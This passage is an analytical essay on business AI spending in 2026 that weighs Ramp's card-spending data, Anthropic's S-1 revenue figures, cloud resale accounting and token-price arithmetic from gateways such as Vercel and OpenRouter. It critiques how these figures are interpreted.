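Kharazian (2026) reports in *Addressing myths on business AI spend* that spending per employee fell in all three tiers in November. Token spending rose slightly that month, so he infers that firms cut spending on subscriptions and rented chips, possibly because of Thanksgiving.

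That inference is weak because the two figures cover different groups of firms. Spending per employee covers all Ramp customers that pay for AI, while token spending covers only those that have connected their accounts to Token Spend Management. The first group's token spending could have fallen while the second group's rose. Thanksgiving is also a poor explanation for a fall in subscription spending, since subscriptions usually cost the same whether or not employees are at work. It better explains a delay in payments, since invoices not approved in the last week of November are paid in December.

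Late transactions may still shrink the fall or enlarge it. Ramp first reported August's drop in the top tier as 9.7%, then revised it to 13% after raising July's figure more than August's.

### How sharply did total spending slow?

Kharazian reports that total AI spending rose 1.65% in October, to a new peak, and 0.6% in November. The November figure is for token spending, and the October figure probably is too, since he breaks it down by lab in terms of tokens. That breakdown shows increases of 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's figure fell 6.2% while Anthropic's rose 5.5%.

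Earlier growth was much faster. Ramp reported in spring 2026 that average monthly token spending had grown 13-fold since January 2025. That is about 20% a month if the period ends in March 2026, the latest month in most of the report's charts. Some of this growth may reflect changes in which firms Ramp could observe, but no plausible correction would bring it down to 1% or 2% a month.

The calendar can account for the slowdown in growth from 1.65% in October to 0.6% in November. Ramp's data show that businesses use far fewer tokens at weekends. September had 21 working days, excluding Labor Day, October had 22, and November had 20, excluding Thanksgiving. If all spending took place on working days, spending per working day would have fallen by 3% in October and risen by 11% in November. Some people do use AI at weekends, so the true swing is smaller, but November still looks stronger than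 October after adjusting for working days.

Other figures from the same token records are another reason not to read much into a difference of one percentage point. Ramp's dashboard shows total token spending 8.9% higher in the week ending October 23 than in the week ending September 25. Anthropic's share rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, and OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. These figures imply that spending on Anthropic rose by about 28% and spending on OpenAI fell by about 14%. The monthly figures for October show spending on both labs nearly flat, with OpenAI's growth slightly higher. The weekly and monthly comparisons can both be correct, but the gap between them is far larger than the gap between 1.65% and 0.6%.

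In another sign of a plateau, AI's share of non-payroll business spending on Ramp fell from 5.96% in August to 5.77% in September, even though median AI spending per employee rose in all three tiers. Firms may have increased their other spending faster, or some of the largest AI buyers may have cut back, which would lower total AI spending without changing the tier medians.

### Growth slows as firms gain experience

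Kharazian also groups firms by how long they have been buying AI, which comes closer to following a starting cohort than the tiers do. A typical firm's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year of buying AI, and the rate falls to 6.8% by the eighteenth month.

Monthly growth of 23.6%, compounded over twelve months, would turn $100 a month into about $1,270. At 6.8% a month, spending still doubles in under a year. Kharazian presents these rates as evidence against limitless demand for AI. They show growth slowing with experience, but they don't show firms reaching a ceiling by month eighteen. The rates also seem to fit CloudZero's panel, where median growth across firms of all experience levels was 13.3% in July.

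Even experienced buyers raise their spending by 6.8% a month, while the total grew by 1.65% or less. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods. Firms reached their eighteenth month at various dates, some of them during the boom in early 2026, while the totals are for October and November. The total also depends mostly on a few very heavy spenders rather than on typical firms.

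The averaging may also exaggerate growth. If a firm's bill goes from $100 to $200 and back to $100, it rises 100% and then falls 50%. Those changes average to 25% growth a month, even though the bill ends where it began. Kharazian doesn't explain whether his averages avoid this, or how he treats firms that stop buying.

New customers present a similar difficulty, because a firm may start using Ramp for its cards and move its invoices over a few months later. Its AI spending would then appear to jump, though only the payment method had changed. Ramp corrects for this in its index of all business spending, but Kharazian mentions no such correction here. Some of the 23.6% may therefore be growth in the use of Ramp.

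### Experienced buyers and frontier models

Kharazian uses the same grouping by experience to argue against a popular explanation for the slowdown, that firms are learning to make do with cheap models. He defines a frontier model as one priced above $15 per million output tokens, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 at $20. These models account for 25.2% of a firm's AI spending after the first month in which it spends $100 on AI, and 64% by month 21.

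This pattern has two possible causes. Firms may move to better models as they find harder work for them, or the firms that started early may have been different from the beginning. A firm in its 21st month in November 2026 must have started by March 2025, when buying AI was less common than it is now. Such firms are more likely to be technology companies whose engineers want the best coding model. Kharazian doesn't describe following one fixed group of firms from its first month to its 21st, which could separate the two causes.

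Shares of spending also make frontier models look more widely used than they are. Frontier models accounted for 67.7% of spending in September, according to Kharazian, but only about 45% of tokens early that month, according to Ramp data reported by Fortune. These figures imply that frontier models cost about two and a half times as much per token as other models. At that ratio, a firm that spends 64% of its budget for models on frontier models uses them for only about 41% of its tokens.

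The trend also depends on whether share is measured in tokens or spending. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in early August to 45% by September, and Kharazian wrote at the time that cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet were driving the growth in volume. Frontier models' share of spending then edged up to 69.5% in October. By December he thought that price cuts on models of every quality explained declines in spending better than a switch to lightweight models did. The two explanations are compatible, since a firm can send routine work to a cheaper model and also pay less for difficult work, and the August figures do show some switching.

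Firms also seem to have a limit on what they will pay for the best model. In July, the first full month after Anthropic released Fable 5, the model accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about half as much and made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Kharazian concluded that Fable 5's results showed an upper bound on what businesses would pay. One month is a short test, because large firms often take longer to approve and try a new model.

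Hardly any of the missing money went to open-weight models. Kharazian puts them at 1% of business AI spending, not counting models that firms run themselves. That agrees with YipitData's finding from cloud bills. More firms use open-weight models than the 1% figure suggests. In August, 6.4% of firms that paid for AI used platforms that offer many models, including open-weight ones, though some of those firms may have used only the closed models there. Kharazian compares open-weight models to budget airlines, which win few passengers from the big carriers but force them to keep fares down.

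### Engineering and customer support

In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kharazian says these teams were spending less than at their summer high, even though they were using more AI. He attributes the modest growth in total spending largely to customer support, whose share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms deployed chatbots to answer customers.

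Such a large change in four months deserves some caution. Ramp had just introduced the department figures, and Kharazian doesn't report how much spending Ramp couldn't classify. Because spending is so concentrated, two or three large companies launching support chatbots could account for much of the increase.

If the shift is real, it may help the labs less than equal growth in engineering would. Answering a question about a late parcel rarely requires the most capable model, and Kharazian expects support teams to favour fast, cheap ones. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) says image and video generation pushes spending up because it costs more than text. So far, businesses use it mainly for advertising and social media.

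### One per cent of firms, 80% of the spending

Ramp's most quoted finding is that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, total spending depends more on a few hundred firms than on tens of thousands of others. If the top 1% cut its spending by 10%, the total would fall by 8%, and the remaining firms, which account for 20%, would have to spend 40% more to make up for it.

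The finding is often reported too broadly. Kharazian himself writes that the 1% account for 80% of the two labs' revenues. Fortune narrows that to enterprise revenue, while 方 applies it to the revenue of leading AI developers in general. SaaStr goes further and infers that the leading labs earn most of their money from several hundred firms whose AI agents work day and night. Ramp's weekend figures count against the claim about agents. Ramp's data can't confirm the claim about revenue, because they cover only what its own customers pay.

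Those records exclude individuals who pay for ChatGPT at home, businesses abroad and American firms that use other payment systems. They probably also exclude much of what firms buy through cloud providers. Including consumers would make the labs' revenue look less concentrated, since there are millions of them and each pays little, but including the labs' very largest customers, some of which may not use Ramp, would make it look more concentrated. The overall effect is unclear, so the 80% isn't a reliable estimate for either lab.

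It also isn't clear how Ramp ranked the firms for this finding. A large bank might be in the top 1% by total spending but not by spending per employee. October's figures allow a rough check. If all firms had the same number of employees and each spent the published median for its tier, the top 1% by spending per employee would account for about 54% of all AI spending. A few extreme spenders could raise that to 80%, as could ranking firms by total spending. The check covers AI from every supplier, not just the two labs, but it suggests that spending among Ramp's customers is heavily concentrated.

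OpenAI's usage data provides some support from outside Ramp. In 2025, OpenAI counted about 9,000 API users that had processed at least 10 billion tokens, and nearly 200 of them had passed a trillion. If each user had processed only the minimum for its group, those 200 would account for about 70% of the tokens processed by all 9,000. This doesn't confirm the 80% figure, because it covers only heavy users and measures tokens instead of dollars, but it makes a similar pattern across OpenAI's wider API business more plausible.

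Software start-ups make up less than 10% of Ramp's customers, and the largest groups include health care, manufacturing and construction firms. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are growing faster than the average US business and are quicker to adopt new technology. But Kharazian describes the top 1% of AI spenders among them as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

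Firms this similar are likely to change their AI spending at the same time. If venture funding dried up, many of them would have to cut costs in the same few months. They also tend to use AI for the same work, mainly coding, so a cheaper coding model could lower all their bills at once. A more varied group of customers with the same total spending would give the labs steadier sales.

### Other payment and purchasing records

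Like Ramp, Brex and Cledara have records of this kind. Brex, a rival card company, built its business on start-ups, so its customers probably resemble Ramp's top tier more than Ramp's median firm. Cledara gives firms separate virtual cards for their software subscriptions. Its records should be useful for studying chatbot seats and small software tools, but they would be little help with large invoices for tokens or rented chips.

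Zip and Tropic work at an earlier stage, helping firms request, negotiate and approve purchases. Their records can include the length of a contract, which would make it possible to spread an annual payment over the year instead of counting it as one month of heavy spending. They are less suited to measuring metered use, because a firm may use much more or less than it expected when it signed. Agreement between Ramp and Brex would only weakly confirm Ramp's results, because their customers are so similar. A contract-based sample of large, older companies would better test whether the stall after July extended beyond firms backed by venture capital.

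## What the sellers' accounts show

Ramp and CloudZero can track only their own customers, while a seller's accounts cover everyone who pays it. The main public record of this kind for an AI lab is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 so it could sell shares on Nasdaq.

A company must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, before it offers shares to the public. The form must include audited annual accounts, recent quarterly results, the main risks to the business, and dealings with large shareholders. Accounting rules also require the company to disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue. Investors can sue over false statements, so the figures deserve more trust than leaks. Albergotti (2026) warned in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed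 it* that leaked numbers rarely match what companies report when they go public. But Bloomberg's leaked figure for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, cited by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was $16.8 billion, within 1% of the amount Anthropic filed a week later.

The filing covers many buyers that the payment panels miss. For example, more than a third of Anthropic's 2025 sales came from outside the United States, and Ramp's index includes no firms there. But a seller doesn't know what its customers buy from rivals, and a toolmaker that builds Claude into its product counts as one customer, however many firms use the tool.

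### Seven quarters of revenue

The table combines figures from Rijo and from *Anthropic*, the research company Sacra's summary of the filing and its November amendment. The figures for the first, third and fourth quarters of 2025 come from subtracting totals for shorter periods from totals for longer ones.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | – | – |
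| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | $0.4 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $0.6 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

The 47% growth in the third quarter of 2026 almost exactly matches the rate in the last quarter of 2025, from a base eight times as large. Most reports on the amended filing compared the third quarter of 2026 with the second, which makes 47% look like a collapse. Growth had slowed throughout 2025 before surging in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the surge to companies taking up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

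Quarterly totals are slow to reveal a turning point, because a steep rise during one quarter raises the next quarter's entire total. Run rates show the timing better. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13 and adding monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to The Decoder. Sacra puts the run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $65 billion in July 2026 and $80 billion at the end of October.

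If Anthropic's revenue had stayed at its July rate of about $65 billion a year through September, it would have taken in about $16.4 billion that quarter. It took in only 3.5% more. Nearly all of the third quarter's growth over the second had therefore happened by July, and sales rose little in the rest of the summer. Ramp's data show a stall at the same time among its heaviest spenders. Anthropic's customers include consumers, foreign firms and very large corporations, so the stall doesn't seem to have been limited to venture-backed American start-ups. However, the calculation depends on a rounded July figure. If the true run rate that month was $60 billion, sales could have grown considerably more in August and September.

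If Sacra's own estimate for October is right, sales had picked up again by then, to a pace about 19% above the third-quarter average. Ramp's weekly token records fit that estimate much better than its monthly figure of 0.5% does. The weekly records show spending on Anthropic rising about 28% between late September and late October.

Mowshowitz, who had expected a recovery in the fourth quarter, offers several reasons for the weak summer: users disliked some of the Claude Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's rules on retaining customer data deterred some buyers from using Fable. He also mentions claims that AI use dips seasonally in the third quarter. He doesn't try to measure any of these effects. Anthropic quantified only one factor, price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by roughly $600 million between the two quarters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's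 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

### Growth from existing customers

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra, which means that its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. The measure divides what a company's customers from a year ago pay now by what they paid then, counting any who have left as zero. Software companies are usually pleased with 120%.

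The figure gives a rough split of revenue between old and new customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. If those customers were paying nine times as much a year later, they supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 73%. Customers who joined during the year supplied the rest. The split could be off by a fair amount, because companies define retention in different ways and some leave out their smallest accounts. Still, it is consistent with CloudZero's panel, where the growth since May came mainly from firms already buying AI.

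Ninefold growth in a year is about 20% a month. That is close to the 23.6% average monthly growth Ramp found among firms in their first year of buying AI, even though Ramp's average counts each firm equally and Anthropic's measure gives big spenders more weight.

Retention is backward-looking, however, and still includes the boom of early 2026. If Anthropic's total revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47%, it would rise 4.6-fold over a year. That rise includes revenue from new customers, so retention would have to drop to roughly half its current level or less. A sharp fall in retention during 2027 would therefore not mean that customers had started leaving.

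### Dependence on a few large customers

In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million. Anthropic warned that many of its largest customers are not bound by long-term contracts and could reduce or stop their spending, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the filing.

No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together supplied about 25%, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Very few companies spend that much on a single software supplier, so some of the five may well resell Claude inside their own products, as coding tools do.

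The top five customers' share of revenue was falling. Sacra reports that other customers supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five. Their share averaged 25% over the first nine months, so it must have been about 29% in the first half. The top five still spent more per quarter than before, but other customers' spending grew faster.

Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 of those pay at least $10 million. Sacra counts over 11,900 customers that each paid $100,000 or more in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230 each, close to the $240 a year that Claude Pro costs at $20 a month.

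These numbers make Ramp's finding that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on the two leading labs look plausible, but don't confirm it. The 11,900 large accounts are 0.03% of Anthropic's 40 million customers, but most of those customers are probably individuals, and Ramp counts only businesses. The filing is also compatible with SaaStr's claim that several hundred firms supply most of the labs' revenue, since the 250 biggest accounts must supply at least 30% of Anthropic's revenue and could supply far more.

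Few of these customers have promised to keep buying. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than it took in during the previous three months. Usage charges supplied 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a customer can cut its usage in a day. Subscriptions are a little steadier, and their share of revenue grew from 17% ($789 million) in 2025 to 21% ($6.9 billion) in the first nine months of 2026.

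Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its sales in those nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic would lose that revenue if it fully enforced its rules.

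Ordinary large companies, by contrast, have barely begun to spend. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter of 2026 their payments to Anthropic made up less than 0.1% of their total expenses.

### Sales through the clouds

The filing also shows how much of Claude's growth came through cloud marketplaces. The dollar amounts below are each period's revenue multiplied by the cloud share, except for 2025, for which 金融界 gives the cloud figure.

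| Period | Total revenue | Cloud share | Sold through clouds | Sold directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion | $2.43 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion |

The cloud share nearly stopped rising in 2026, and may have stopped altogether. The figures up to 2025 cover only Amazon and Google, while the 2026 figure also includes Microsoft, which signed a cloud agreement with Anthropic in November 2025. If Microsoft supplied more than one percentage point of the 48% share in 2026, the combined share of Amazon and Google fell.

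Customers moving from Anthropic's API to a cloud account probably explain only part of the cloud growth. A large migration would have held back direct sales, but those grew ninefold in 2025 and then more than tripled in six months of 2026. New spending must account for most of the increase in both direct and cloud sales.

When Anthropic sells through a cloud provider, it also relies on that provider to collect payments. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and third parties such as Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warns that disputes or delays in these payments could hurt its cash flow. It also warns that the cloud companies, which sell rival models, can see its prices and contract terms.

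### Gross and net booking

The 16 cents per dollar that Amazon and Google kept in 2025 came to about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales. 龙 attributes that calculation to Reuters, so it is not a rate that Anthropic disclosed. The Information separately estimated the 2025 fees at about $360 million, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026).

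Anthropic uses gross booking, so its revenue includes those fees. Under net booking, its 2025 revenue would have been 7.7% lower, at $4.23 billion instead of $4.59 billion. Its operating loss of more than $8 billion would have been the same, because net booking removes the same amount from revenue and costs.

The rate of 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales may not last. In 2024, the fees were about $1.3 million, according to PYMNTS, or roughly one cent per dollar. New contract terms or a change in how Anthropic recorded the payments could explain the increase. The Information expected fees of $1.9 billion for 2026, but at 16 cents per dollar and an unchanged cloud share of sales, Anthropic would have paid about $2.6 billion by September.

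OpenAI books many of its cloud sales differently from Anthropic. When a customer buys OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI counts only its 20% cut as revenue, The Decoder reports, citing The Information. This lowers reported revenue much more than subtracting a resale fee would. If Anthropic had counted only 20 cents of every dollar that customers spent on Claude through cloud providers, its 2025 revenue would have been $2.86 billion.

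| Method | Anthropic's 2025 revenue | Difference from the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full price of cloud sales (Anthropic's method) | $4.59 billion | – |
| Full price minus the clouds' fees | $4.23 billion | −7.7% |
| Only 20% of cloud sales (as OpenAI counts Azure sales) | $2.86 billion | −38% |

### OpenAI's $8 billion objection

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic was overstating its $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors* attributes the accusation to Anthropic's practice of booking revenue gross. By June, according to Reuters, OpenAI was telling both investors and employees that the practice inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions.

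Resale fees alone cannot account for $8 billion. If 48% of a $30 billion run rate came through clouds, those sales were $14.4 billion, and fees of 16 cents per dollar would total about $2.3 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who puts the effect of net booking at 6% to 10% of revenue, or $1.8 billion to $3 billion of the $30 billion. Dresser's $8 billion is about 56 cents per dollar of cloud sales, so she must have assumed a far higher fee or excluded more than the fee, perhaps by treating the clouds as the real sellers of Claude, as OpenAI does with Microsoft on Azure.

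Under American accounting rules, a company that controls a service before the customer receives it is the "principal" and records the full price as revenue. A company that merely arranges the sale for someone else is an "agent" and records only its commission. Signs of control include being responsible for delivering the service, bearing the risk of unsold stock, and setting the price, while sending the invoice counts for little.

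Anthropic maintains that it is the principal because it sets Claude's prices and delivers the service. Bedrock's public terms support this. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that the terms name Anthropic as the seller and apply its conditions of use, although AWS bills the customer and Claude runs on AWS's machines. Anthropic's case is weakest on delivery, since it depends on AWS's computers to answer each request and so doesn't deliver the service alone. But AWS cannot set Claude's price or promise what the model will do, so Anthropic's position seems reasonable. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can legitimately reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

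OpenAI's own practice is less strict than its complaint suggests. It also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI states its revenue before deducting that payment. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* was sceptical of both companies' run rates and doubted Dresser's claim that OpenAI's figures were close to what a public company would have to report.

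The choice of method can't explain Anthropic's lead. In September 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion. Axios calculates that subtracting 6% to 10% from Anthropic's figure would still leave it $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. A fairer comparison would instead raise OpenAI's figure by counting the full price of its Azure sales, five times the cut it now records. How much that would narrow the gap depends on the size of those sales.

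Gross booking is more useful for measuring what businesses spend on AI, because it records what they paid. Net booking is better for judging what a lab has left to spend on its own staff and computing.

### One $100 sale in two sets of accounts

Suppose a bank spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock. AWS charges Anthropic a resale fee, plus an infrastructure fee for the computing that answers the bank's requests. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that by early 2026 Anthropic kept around 65% of its revenue after paying to run its models for customers, which suggests a computing charge of about $35. The table uses that estimate and the 2025 resale fee of 16 cents per dollar.

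| Item | In AWS's accounts | In Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's payment | No revenue, because AWS collects it for Anthropic | $100 of revenue |
| Resale fee | $16 of revenue | $16 of sales and marketing costs |
| Computing for the bank's requests | $35 of revenue | $35 of computing costs |
| Total revenue | $51 | $100 |

Adding the two companies' revenues gives $151, although the bank spent $100. AWS's $51 is part of the bank's money and has been counted twice. Anthropic has $49 left, and if it spends $30 of that on AWS computing to train its next model, AWS's revenue rises to $81 and the sum to $181. An analyst can avoid double counting by counting only the bank's payment or by subtracting everything the two companies pay each other.

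The resale fee could now be higher than 16 cents per dollar of sales. PYMNTS, again citing The Information, reports that roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon has gone to Amazon. That was compatible with a 16-cent fee in 2025, when Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the gross margin on running Claude at 38%. If Amazon still takes half and the margin is 65%, its fee would be about 32 cents. Axios' source gives a lower estimate of 12 to 21 cents per dollar of cloud sales, so the fee probably hasn't doubled.

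Anthropic also used to pay AWS more than it earned from its own customers. It spent $1.35 billion on AWS in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to a source with knowledge of the billing quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $2.55 billion in those nine months. Investors covered the difference, and Amazon was one of the biggest. EconoTimes reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and the end of 2025, about twice what Anthropic paid AWS over the 21 months. A good part of AWS's early AI revenue may therefore have been Amazon's own money. Since then, customers' payments to Anthropic have overtaken its computing costs, so more of what it pays AWS comes from sales.

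Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic and records a gain when the lab's value rises. These gains add to Amazon's profits but are not AI revenue. Rijo reports that in one quarter of early 2026, Amazon's income from the stake was greater than its earnings from advertising.

### What Claude does for AWS's margins

AWS's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, rose by 2.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while other cloud companies' margins mostly lagged. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute this mostly to Claude sales through Bedrock. They estimate that Bedrock accounted for only 4% of AWS's revenue but 30% of the increase in its gross profit over the previous year. They also estimate that 80% to 90% or more of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models.

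The $100 example shows why such sales are profitable. AWS needs chips, power and buildings to earn the $35 for computing, but it needs hardly any extra equipment to earn the $16 resale fee. The report estimates Bedrock's operating margin at about 55%, well above its estimate for ordinary chip rental. Amazon also saves money by using its own chips, which AWS's chief executive said in November 2025 were handling more than half of Bedrock's tokens.

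These estimates depend on SemiAnalysis's reading of a confidential contract, which it believes combines a flat infrastructure fee, a share of revenue, and further payments when sales pass certain levels. SemiAnalysis sells its financial model to investors, and outsiders can't check the contract terms. By its estimates, Bedrock contributed a large share of AWS's additional gross profit, but 70% came from other business.

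Comparisons with other clouds are difficult because companies allocate costs differently. Google Cloud's margin reached a record, but Alphabet books the cost of training its Gemini models outside the cloud division. The unit whose budget includes those costs and other shared AI research spent $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company that rents chips under a long contract must pay whether or not it uses them, but Bedrock's income depends on how many tokens customers buy, so a slump in Claude sales would quickly reduce AWS's profits.

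### How much of cloud growth comes from AI labs

A cloud provider's AI revenue combines what labs pay to rent computing with what other businesses pay for models, and only the model sales are evidence of demand from ordinary businesses.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate how AI revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was split between rented infrastructure and models sold by the token. The last column is their AI share multiplied by the fraction of AI revenue that came from rented infrastructure.

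| Cloud provider | AI share of revenue | Infrastructure as a share of AI revenue | Rented AI infrastructure as a share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 10% | Up to 63% | Up to 6% |
| Azure | 27% | Over 80% | Over 22% |
| Google Cloud | 36% | Over 80% | Over 29% |

Google Cloud had the largest AI share and was growing by more than 60% a year. Much of that growth could reflect a few big contracts, including chip sales to Anthropic that may have brought Google one-off royalties. At Microsoft, the authors say, the vast majority of AI computing goes to OpenAI, so OpenAI may supply about a fifth of Azure's revenue. OpenAI's signed orders for future computing were 2.5 times Azure's annual revenue. AWS's growth has come more from selling models. Amazon reported that revenue from Bedrock, AWS's model service, grew 170% in the first quarter, and in May SemiAnalysis expected Bedrock to add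 nine percentage points to AWS's growth in the second quarter.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Bedrock has a run rate of $5.5 billion and accounts for 37% of AWS's AI revenue. That implies a total of just under $15 billion, which agrees with the figure Dubach used. But if 80% to 90% of Bedrock's revenue comes from Claude, the overlap with Anthropic's accounts through resale was $4.4 billion to $5 billion, rather than the $7 billion Dubach assumed. The $7 billion deduction could still be about right, because AWS's other AI revenue includes what Anthropic pays to rent chips.

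Anthropic's spending on computing accounts for a modest part of the cloud market's growth. Synergy put cloud infrastructure spending at $143 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about $43 billion more than a year earlier. Over the same period, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled to roughly $5.5 billion, an increase of about $4.2 billion. Even if all of that increase had gone to companies in Synergy's total, Anthropic would have accounted for only about a tenth of the growth. OpenAI probably accounted for more, given how large a customer it is for Azure.

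## What token counts and prices add

Cloud bills, card payments and sellers' accounts all measure money. Token records also measure how much customers use, which makes it possible to split a change in spending into quantity and price:

spending = tokens × effective price

The effective price is the average price customers pay per token, or total spending divided by total tokens. The growth factor for spending is therefore the growth factor for token use times the growth factor for the effective price. If a firm uses twice as many tokens and pays 40% less for each, its spending grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or 20%. If the price halves instead, spending stays flat even though use has doubled. Spending can also rise without any extra use. A firm that moves 10 million tokens a day from a model costing $1 per million to one costing $2 doubles its spending, though it may get better answers.

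The same arithmetic can catch errors. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that tokens on Ramp's panel grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, while prices fell 43%. But dividing 4.7 by 11.1 gives an average price per token of 0.42 times its starting level, a fall of 58%. Unless the 43% covers a different period, it looks more like the share of the original price that remained than the size of the drop.

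### Vercel's gateway in May and June

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that lets developers' software send requests to many labs' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) tracks this traffic each month. In May 2026, tokens rose 20% and spending rose 43%, so the average price per token rose about 19% (1.43 / 1.20 ≈ 1.19).

That can happen without any lab raising its prices. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with very cheap open-weight models, released its V4 models, and its share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, though its share of spending was only about 1%. The table sets April's totals at 100 and rounds DeepSeek's April token share up to 1%.

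| | Tokens, April | Tokens, May | Spending, April | Spending, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| All other labs | 99 | 100 | 99.8 | 141.6 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 100 | 143 |

DeepSeek accounted for nearly all the added tokens but very little of the added spending. Anthropic accounted for about 32 of the 43 points of added spending. Its price per token rose only about 3%, so the increase came from customers doing more of their work on models that were already expensive.

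In June, tokens rose 29% and spending rose 27%, so the effective price per token barely changed. Open-weight models' share of tokens had risen from 11% in April to 29%, which lowered the average price. But closed frontier models' price per token rose about 12%, largely offsetting the decline.

Vercel values all this use at published list prices, because many customers bring their own contracts with the labs. Its spending figures therefore don't reflect private discounts, and its effective price may be higher than what large customers pay.

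The gap between token share and spending share is even wider on OpenRouter, a routing service popular with developers. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, but closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. On Ramp, open-weight models' 1% of spending would correspond to about 9% of tokens if they cost a tenth as much per token as the other models there.

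### October on Ramp

Ramp's October figures have the opposite pattern to Vercel's May figures. Spending rose 1.65%, and Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% "over the last month". Dividing 1.0165 by 0.79 gives 1.29, which implies that token use rose 29%.

That answer is right only if both figures cover the same purchases in the same weeks. They probably don't cover the same suppliers, since *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes Ramp's price index as limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. This difference matters little, because spending on the two labs rose 2.1% and 0.5%, and any combination of those rates gives token growth of 27% to 29%.

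The dates are a bigger problem, because Kharazian published his letter on November 11 and his "last month" may run well into November. Ramp's index stood at 68 cents per million tokens in early September. By October 22 it was 48% below a peak of $1.22, or about 63 cents, a fall of only 7% since early September. Reports in September gave the peak as $1.15, so Ramp may have revised the series in between. Scaling the 68 cents up to match makes the fall 12%. A 21% drop within October would require either a rise in September or a sharp fall in the last days of October. Token use probably grew by less than 29% in October, though Kharazian reports that it still outpaced spending.

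### List price, effective price and the price of performance

Claude Opus 4.6 has a list price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to Tunguz. Businesses in Ramp's token records paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for it in April 2026, a fifth of the lower list price.

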